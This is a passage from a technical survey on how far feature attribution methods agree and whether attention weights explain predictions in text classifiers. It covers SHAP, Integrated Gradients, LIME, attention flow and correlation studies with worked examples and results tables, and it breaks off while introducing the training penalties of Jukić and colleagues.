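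In practice, users often accept the software's default. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that KernelSHAP in the most widely used software package computes the marginal version. A program computing that version can fill all the absent inputs from one background record or draw each from a different record. For $F=x_1x_2$ with two equally common records, (0,0) and (1,1), the average output is 0.5 over real records and 0.25 over mixed ones, so the scores for (1,1) must add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

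### What attributions cannot reveal about local behaviour

Methods can agree on a score that does not show how the model will respond to a change in the input. For example, suppose models A and B each have a single input $x$, with a baseline of 0 and a record at 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with slope −1 and passes through 1 at $x=1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the record, so Shapley, IG and leave-one-out all give the input a score of 1. But a small increase in $x$ from the record raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

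Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and IG are, whether the baseline is one record or many. A method is linear if, in an additive model, it gives each input the score that input would get if its own term were the whole model.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions, such as "rises" and "falls", of how the output behaves as one input moves within some distance $\delta$ of its current value. It requires two assumptions. First, the input can vary over an interval wider than that neighbourhood, and the baseline puts some weight on the part of the interval outside it. Second, the class of possible models contains functions that behave as described inside the neighbourhood and continue outside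 it in two linear pieces. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, can represent such functions at moderate size.

Under these conditions, any rule that decides from the attributions alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule gives the answer "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is the probability that it gives "rises" when the output rises. Both are worst-case values over the class of models. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 on both, and a rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1. "No better than random guessing" means that attributions cannot improve on this trade-off. The result concerns guarantees across the whole class, so it doesn't imply that SHAP scores are noise or that half of all readings are wrong.

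The proof generalises the example of models A and B. For any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both, because the score also depends on the model's output between the neighbourhood and the baseline, where that output is free to vary. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since a model may depend on only one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, such as deciding whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some quantity to improve the prediction. The other is the search for spurious features, such as checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. A positive score does not imply that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the input. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values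 near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem implies that these values don't justify that conclusion, though it may still be true.

A worst case over all ReLU networks may not reflect networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more ordinary models. They proved that for the curves $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, a complete and linear method gets the direction wrong at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and compared each network's true response with the response its attributions suggested. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular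 tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the datasets contained text or time series, so the size of the problem for sequence classifiers is still unknown.

The theorem does not cover every case. SHAP and IG recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient is correct by definition for a sufficiently small change to an input. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out, which is not complete, but leave-one-out tests only one replacement and cannot distinguish models A and B either. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also works. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response to a 5% change in over 90% of cases, with no false alarms. Questions about a single word often need fewer runs, and testing the effect of deleting it takes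 only one extra run.

The theorem also doesn't determine whether two methods will agree, because it doesn't compare methods with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, but IG and baseline Shapley agree on every multilinear function.

Günther and colleagues find a related limit by asking whether an explanation narrows down which function the model could be. They take all the functions in some class that give the observed prediction, then keep those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function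 can have a tiny, steep ripple at the input being explained. They become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small.

Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on what one already knows about the model, and "any differentiable function" is a very weak description of a trained classifier. As remedies, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose how smooth or simple their model is or supply explanations that hold for a whole neighbourhood of the record instead of a single point.

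## What attention weights measure

In an LSTM with one attention layer, the attention weight $\alpha_t$ only sets how much of the hidden state $h_t$ reaches the classifier. The effect on the prediction also depends on what $h_t$ contains and on the layers that follow. Attention weights therefore do not measure changes in the model's output, as SHAP, IG and leave-one-out do.

### A weight is not a contribution

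For a three-word review and a linear final layer with parameters $\theta$, the output for the class "positive" is $F(x)=\sum_t\alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t=\theta^\top h_t$ is the class score of state $t$. This score is the output the model would give if all its attention were on that state.

| Word | Weight | Class score | Contribution | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
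| pleasant | 0.2 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| awful | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.22 |

"Film" has by far the largest weight but contributes nothing, because the final layer maps its state to zero. The other two words make equal and opposite contributions, although one has twice the weight of the other. Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show this difference in sign. Leaving out a word here means setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. Without "film", the other weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the output is 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2) = 0, the same as before. Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and the leave-one-out ranking by absolute value is −1/3.

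With rescaling, the general formula is

$$\text{LOO}_t=\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,\bigl(s_t-F(x)\bigr).$$

A word with a weight of 0.7 therefore has no effect whenever its class score equals the current output. The contributions $\alpha_ts_t$ are closer to the leave-one-out scores than the weights alone are, but they depend on where zero is on the class-score scale. For example, adding 3 to every class score makes "film" the largest contributor, at 2.1, but leaves all three leave-one-out scores unchanged.

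The example also assumes that each state belongs to one word. In a bidirectional LSTM, the state at "film" can carry information about "awful", so a large weight on "film" may be how "awful" affects the prediction, though a heatmap would still highlight "film". Deleting "awful" would change all three states and all three weights, so its effect can't be determined from the attention layer. Bastings and Filippova (2020) make this one of their main objections to using attention as an explanation in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each representation may already combine several inputs, whereas IG and leave-one-out cover the whole path from the word embeddings to the output.

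### Gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas that relate attention weights to two other kinds of explanation. Their classifier is a simplified transformer with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output layer that reads only what the classification token attends to. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is

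$$\nabla_{e_t}F=\alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{s_t-F(x)}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^\top q\right].$$

The matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn embeddings into keys and values, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, and $q$ is the classification token's query. The class score is now $s_t=W_\ell v_t$. A small change in the embedding alters the token's value vector, which gives the first term in the bracket, and its attention weight, which gives the second. The second term contains the same difference $s_t-F(x)$ as the leave-one-out formula.

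The factor $\alpha_t$ helps explain why gradients and attention weights often correlate. Holding the attention weights fixed when taking the gradient removes the second term and makes the bracket the same vector for every token. The gradient lengths then rank the tokens exactly as attention does, whatever their class scores. Multiplying the same gradient by the token's embedding gives the token's contribution, $\alpha_ts_t$, which may rank the tokens very differently.

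Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear regression to the outputs, as KernelSHAP does, but weights the subsets differently. In a long document of distinct words, and again with one head, the LIME coefficient of a word is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\left(\alpha_ts_t-\alpha_t^{u}s_t^{u}\right),$$

where $\alpha_t^{u}$ and $s_t^{u}$ are the weight and class score that the unknown-word token would have in the same position. LIME thus compares the word's contribution with that of its replacement. If the output layer cancels a word's value vector, its attention weight disappears from the first product, however large it is.

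In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, attention gives the highest weight to "popular", unlike all the other methods shown. LIME and gradient-times-input both mark "questionable" as negative, which attention cannot do. Averaging the weights across heads can also produce a different attention ranking from taking the largest weight across heads.

The derivation shows that the weights in this model omit the value vectors and the output layer. It covers a single layer without residual connections or a feed-forward network, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the approximation errors could accumulate in deeper models. But greater depth would hardly bring attention weights closer to contributions, because it adds more transformations between the weights and the output.

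### Attention flow and Shapley values

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, treats the attention matrices as a flow network. Each position in one layer connects to each position in the next, and the attention weight between them is the connection's capacity. A max-flow algorithm then computes how much can flow from the input tokens to the output.

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values but that attention flows are, for one particular game. The players are all the tokens in a single layer, and the payoff for a group is the total flow when only its members can pass flow on. This payoff depends only on the attention graph, not on value vectors or class scores, so even if their proof is correct, attention flow does not estimate what SHAP measures. Ethayarajh and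 Jurafsky also note that total flow reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct.

Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Suppose tokens $a$ and $b$ each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 to the same position, and that position has only one outgoing pipe, also of capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5 to the output, but the two together can also send only 0.5. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.25 each. A max-flow algorithm may instead send 0.5 from $a$ and nothing from $b$, although the two tokens are interchangeable.

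Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. In the example, each token gets 0.5 and the payoff for both together is 1, twice what the network can carry. They rightly call the link to Shapley values trivial, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Attention weights are also the Shapley values of such a game, so calling a score a Shapley value is informative only if the payoff is specified. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out attention weights by assuming that an absent token's attention goes to the other tokens. They also claim that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values outside a degenerate case, which is too strong, because the two are equal for every additive model.

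### Jain and Wallace's correlation test

Jain and Wallace (2019) presented the best-known evidence against attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" used seven binary text classification datasets, four question-answering datasets and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with one attention layer. For comparison, the paper also tested a convolutional encoder and an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so each state contains information about only its own word.

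For each test example, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, absolute gradient and leave-one-out score. They took the gradient of the output with respect to the word's indicator in the input. The leave-one-out score was half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities when they deleted the word. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and each of the other two, with ranges across classes or, for bAbI question answering, across the three tasks.

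| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
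| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN (questions on news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI (questions on short stories) | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With the BiLSTM, tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. With averaging encoders, tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 overall and from 0.65 to 0.81 on the seven classification datasets. Nearly all the correlations on the long medical documents were statistically significant, mainly because a weak correlation is easier to detect in a text with more words.

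Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took gradients, so that they could measure how the output responds to a word at the attention weight shown in the heatmap. For an averaging encoder, this guarantees some agreement between gradients and attention, because a word's gradient score is its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word. In a BiLSTM, a word affects every state, so its gradient mixes the weights of all positions. Leave-one-out avoids the effect of fixed weights because the model recomputes its attention after the deletion. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out was still about 0.375 higher for averaging encoders than for BiLSTMs, so the fixed weights cannot explain the whole gap between the encoders. Jain and Wallace attribute the gap to the mixing of words in the LSTM's states, and the comparison supports this explanation.

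Jain and Wallace also considered whether the low correlations might come from noise, since a long text contains many irrelevant words whose importance rankings are not meaningful. Such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet on average, that correlation was 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the correlation of either method with attention, although SNLI was an exception in the leave-one-out comparison. They concede that attention may still agree with the other methods on the few most important words, which tau over a whole document would not show.

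### Permuted and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights lead to different predictions. They shuffled each example's weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in output. The change was often small even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In a negative film review where the weights were concentrated on "waste", the median change was 0.006.

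They then searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many examples, the divergence came close to the maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was" with essentially no change in the prediction.

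Diabetes was an exception. In summaries that the model classified as positive, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and the search found no very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes when the model attends to other words.

The worked example shows why adversarial weights are usually easy to find. The weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give an output of 0, and so do (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0, 0). If all states had the same class score, every possible set of weights would give the same output. An LSTM that spreads the evidence over many states comes close to this. As Sarpong and Commey say in summarising the objection, the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights. But the trained model and the input together do determine them, and an explanation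 of one prediction concerns that model.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019), a follow-up on hospital records, found a similar tau between attention and gradients, ranging from 0.24 to 0.49 for LSTMs and from 0.55 to 0.89 for encoders without context. Attention clearly helped these models. For one-year mortality, it raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.74 to 0.83. Replacing the learned weights at test time with weights based on each word's coefficient in a logistic regression lowered the area only to 0.80. The substitute weights also favour predictive words, so this is less striking than the same result from an arbitrary shuffle would be, but it shows that a useful attention layer need not depend on one exact set of weights.

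### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the experiments with altered weights. They object first that a model computes its attention with parameters trained together with all its other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each example, so they never showed that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only one. When 179 weights combine into a single probability, we should expect other combinations to give the same result.

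Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of Jain and Wallace's classification datasets, using the same LSTM design. In the first, they trained a model with attention fixed at equal weights. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. This removes the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results, those for 20 Newsgroups, but the general pattern remains on the other four datasets, where tau between attention and gradients was only 0.37 to 0.47.

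The second test measured how much attention varies without an adversary by retraining the model with eight random seeds. On SST the weights stayed much the same. On Diabetes they varied considerably for negative cases, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. A heatmap for a negative Diabetes case therefore describes one trained network and may change if the developers retrain it.

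In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed external attention weights on a simple network that processes each word separately. The table compares its F1 scores under several sets of weights with the LSTM's.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
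|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task. This does not establish that the weights are faithful, because the simple network's success with them does not show how the LSTM used them.

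The adversary in the last column comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to match the original's predictions on all examples while making its attention as different as possible. On each of the four datasets, they found an adversary with a mean divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, an average change in prediction of at most 0.036 and an F1 score similar to the original's. Preserving predictions was harder than in Jain and Wallace's search, which overstated how freely attention can change, but on SST attention could change almost arbitrarily without affecting predictions.

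Adversarial attention weights guided the simple network poorly, which Wiegreffe and Pinter regard as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful. But the IMDB figures also support the opposing side, because the adversarial LSTM itself reached an F1 of 0.905 with weights that gave the simple network only 0.700. It attended to unhelpful positions but still classified well, presumably because its hidden states there contained evidence from other words. A trained model can therefore have misleading attention and normal accuracy, which the first objection had left unproven.

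### Erasing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an easier test of attention. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, not how those states relate to words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the final layer, as in the leave-one-out column of the worked example. The models classified Yahoo questions by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating, with five or ten classes. Some attended over all the words in a document and others over sentence representations.

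Erasing the state with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random state. In the exceptions, the two states tended to have similar weights. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random state's weight by 0.4, the difference in effect was often near zero. In recurrent models that attended over sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of cases. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

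They therefore erased states cumulatively in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but more than ranking by the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better still. In the worked example, where the output is a weighted sum, these gradients are the class scores 0, 1 and −2, and the products are the contributions.

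The test favours signed rankings. To change the predicted class, one should remove the states that support it. A gradient can distinguish these from the states that oppose it, but an attention weight cannot, so ranking by attention wastes erasures on opposing states. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance concerns only the predicted class. An attention weight might better measure influence in any direction, although the zero class score of "film" shows that it can fail at this too.

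Their comparison of encoders is the clearest evidence on mixing. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their prediction until most of the attention weights were removed. Models with convolutional encoders, which combine a word only with its close neighbours, changed their prediction much sooner, and models with no encoder changed theirs even sooner. Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. In models that attended directly over words, using no encoder instead of a recurrent one made the weights more readable but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

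Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable result for the same kind of BiLSTM. They grouped the hidden states by attention rank and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. Higher-ranked states tended to carry more, except where the weights were nearly equal. This result is an average over a test set, so individual explanations could still be seriously wrong. A state can also carry information about the output without affecting it, if other states contain the same information.

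Jain and Wallace established that BiLSTM attention agrees only modestly with gradients and leave-one-out, a finding their critics accept. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that the weights are far from arbitrary and that altered weights count as evidence only if a trained model produces them. These findings leave little reason to prefer attention for identifying which words produced a prediction. Bastings and Filippova point out that computing a gradient requires only one additional backward pass, and they find it odd to validate attention against gradients when the gradients are already available. They still consider attention worth studying for its role inside the model. Their argument applies mainly to developers who need faithful explanations, and it does not show that any particular alternative is reliable.

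### Gradient-weighted attention and attention-based Shapley values

More recent work mostly combines attention with gradients. Grad-SAM (Barkan and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each attention weight in a transformer by the positive part of its gradient and combines the products over all layers and heads. In the worked example, the products before negative gradients are set to zero are 0, +0.2 and −0.2, so the gradient adds the information about the class score that attention weights lack. Setting negative gradients to zero removes "awful" from the explanation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes such variants as an improvement on raw attention. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that attention rollout still lacks a theoretical justification.

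Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, built Shapley values from these products. They averaged the gradient-weighted attention matrices over layers and heads to get a matrix $M$, then defined three games in which the tokens are players. In the simplest, the payoff for a group $S$ is

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{\text{CLS},i},$$

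the gradient-weighted attention from the classification token to the group's members. Because this payoff is a plain sum, the Shapley formula just returns the entries of $M$, up to scale, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. The other two games use attention between pairs of tokens.

The methods were compared on BERT, a transformer for text, by masking the tokens each method ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The average fall is called comprehensiveness, and a higher value indicates a better ranking.

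| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Gradient weighting clearly helped when the ranking used only attention from the classification token. Grad-SAM, which also counts attention between all other tokens, did no better than raw attention from the classification token on two of the three datasets. The choice of attention weights can therefore matter as much as gradient weighting. The summed pairwise game reached only 0.166, 0.125 and 0.102, so the Shapley calculation does not explain the simplest game's success.

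Gradient-weighted attention performs well for a method that needs much less computation than SHAP, and on IMDB it beat SHAP in this test. In a second test, which kept the highest-ranked tokens and masked the rest, SHAP did better on all three datasets, though only slightly on SST-2. Both tests resemble SHAP's own procedure of masking tokens and rerunning the model, which may give SHAP an advantage. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which builds its attributions from a transformer's activations, also outperformed raw attention and rollout in removal tests on AG News.

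Gradient weighting does not solve the problem of mixed states. In a deep transformer, the representation at a word's position in layer 10 may contain little of that word, but averaging over layers still credits the word with the attention its position receives there. Eggen and colleagues note that their method assumes information reaches the output mainly through attention. Because attention connects pairs of tokens, they also compared it with Shapley interaction values, which measure two tokens' joint effect on the prediction. In a preliminary analysis of selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with these values, while the gradients with respect to the weights correlated more strongly.

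## How far the rankings agree on text classifiers

The methods' formulas allow anything from identical rankings to a full reversal, so only measurement can show how far they agree on a trained text classifier. The usual reference point is the comparison Neely and colleagues published in 2022. Their models are small by 2026 standards and their scores are outdated, but later studies on larger transformers compare fewer methods or far fewer texts.

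### Two models and five datasets

Neely and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with one attention layer, the design that Jain and Wallace had used, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In two of their five datasets, SST-2 and IMDb (limited to reviews of at most 240 tokens), the model classifies the sentiment of a single text. The other three contain pairs of sentences: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and Quora, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates.

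They trained each model with three random seeds, explained 500 test items per seed and averaged Kendall's tau over the items. Methods that need a baseline used the padding token as it. "Attention" in the table means the raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

| Pair of methods | Model | SST-2 | IMDb | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG and GradientSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
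| | DistilBERT | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| IG and LIME | BiLSTM | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
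| Attention and IG | BiLSTM | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The top two pairs share most of their computation. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, left these pairs out of its averages. The mean tau among the remaining pairs without attention was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. The mean tau between attention and the other methods was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT.

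With a single padding baseline, GradientSHAP is a random estimate of IG, so a tau of 0.97 is expected. Tau probably drops to 0.39–0.55 on DistilBERT because of sampling error, since a few random points represent the path poorly if the gradient changes a lot along it. An estimator that noisy can't agree well with any other method either, so some of the other low scores in the DistilBERT rows may also be noise.

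Mismatched baselines, which Koenen and Wright consider the main cause of disagreement, are unlikely to explain it here. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then comparing how they fill in absent inputs. IG, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP variants largely pass these checks because Neely and colleagues ran them all with one library, one baseline and one score per token.

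Interactions between words may explain the disagreement better. For sentence pairs, the BiLSTM's final layers receive the product and the absolute difference of the two sentence vectors, so the output depends on combinations of words from both sentences, and the methods divide credit for these combinations differently. The average tau over all methods on the BiLSTM was 0.42 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs. DistilBERT multiplies representations in every attention layer for every task, and its tau values are low for both single texts and pairs.

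The attention rows need a separate explanation. Neely and colleagues also tested models with equal attention weights, which hardly changed the BiLSTM's accuracy (0.823 instead of 0.826 on SST-2 and 0.874 instead of 0.872 on IMDb). Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument implies that learned weights have little to explain when replacing them makes so little difference. Equal weights lowered DistilBERT's accuracy on MNLI from 0.779 to 0.599, so that model does need its learned attention, yet rollout's agreement with IG there was still only 0.19. One reason is that attention weights don't depend on which class is being explained. When *Contrast-CAT* compared each method's token rankings for two different classes, the correlations were near 1 for raw attention and rollout but below 0.05 for several methods that weight attention by gradients.

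### Agreement as a test of an explanation

Jain and Wallace treated weak correlation with other methods as evidence against attention, and several later papers presented stronger correlation as evidence that they had improved it. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using correlation as evidence in either direction. If IG, LIME and DeepSHAP hardly correlate with one another on DistilBERT, none of them can serve as the standard for judging attention.

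That is sound, but disagreement is still informative when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP should both approximate Shapley values. If both did this accurately, their rankings would match except among tokens with nearly equal scores. Their tau on DistilBERT is 0.04 to 0.18, so at least one of them is probably a poor guide to the Shapley ranking on that model. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable, which is too weak.

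Their second argument uses a sentence from SST-2. Every method except IG highlights the word "technically", and the heatmaps look similar at first glance. But the average tau across the methods is 0.01, because they rank the other words differently. This is a good objection to computing tau over every token, but a weaker one to comparing methods at all, since a measure that gives more weight to the top tokens would reflect the agreement on that word.

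There may be no single ideal ranking, since Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley can rank the same inputs differently and each be correct by its own definition.

The 2022 paper instead recommends trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, if possible together with diagnostic tests. The 2021 version recommended only the diagnostic tests, which was better advice because human intuition measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, rated IG above KernelSHAP and rollout on DistilBERT partly because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". If the model had relied on something else, a faithful method would have scored worse on this criterion.

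### Kendall's tau or Pearson's r

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, attribute part of the low agreement to the use of rank correlation. In their toy example, one method scores the first six words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" from 0.01 up to 0.06 and "great" at 1.00. The other scores the same six words from 0.06 down to 0.01 and "great" at 0.80. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, but Kendall's tau is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 word pairs are in opposite order. Pearson's r, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, is 0.99.

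Jukić and colleagues computed Kendall's tau and Pearson's r for DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and two SHAP variants, using the same two model designs as Neely and colleagues. The datasets were SST-2, IMDb, a set of film snippets labelled subjective or objective, and a set of questions labelled by type. Pearson's r was higher than tau in every comparison except for one pair of methods, which agreed perfectly on both measures. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that trivial differences had lowered tau.

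But r is usually the larger number even when the amount of agreement is the same. For normally distributed scores the two have a fixed relation,

$$r=\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right).$$

Tau between DeepLIFT and IG was 0.35 for the BiLSTM on SST-2, which corresponds to a Pearson's r of 0.52. The measured r was 0.54, so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the change of scale. On IMDb, tau was 0.28, which corresponds to an r of 0.43, but the measured r was 0.60. There the methods seem to agree more on the strongest words than on the rest. The toy example also shows that Pearson's r has the opposite weakness to tau, since one dominant word raises r to 0.99 even though the methods rank all the other words in reverse order. Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson's r and Spearman's rho, and report similar results.

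The two studies' results differ by more than the choice of measure can explain. Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.87 between DeepLIFT and IG for the BiLSTM on SST-2, compared with 0.35 in the later study. Both groups used the same network design, data split and software library. They started from different word embeddings, and Neely and colleagues explained a sample while the other group explained the whole test set, but neither difference obviously accounts for so large a gap. A published tau is therefore a poor predictor of the tau for another team's model, even on the same dataset.

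### Training a model so that the methods agree

Jukić and colleagues suspected that the methods disagree because the hidden states mix information from many words. To test this, they trained models with one of two extra penalties:

$$\text{conicity}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h),\qquad \text{tying}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2.$$

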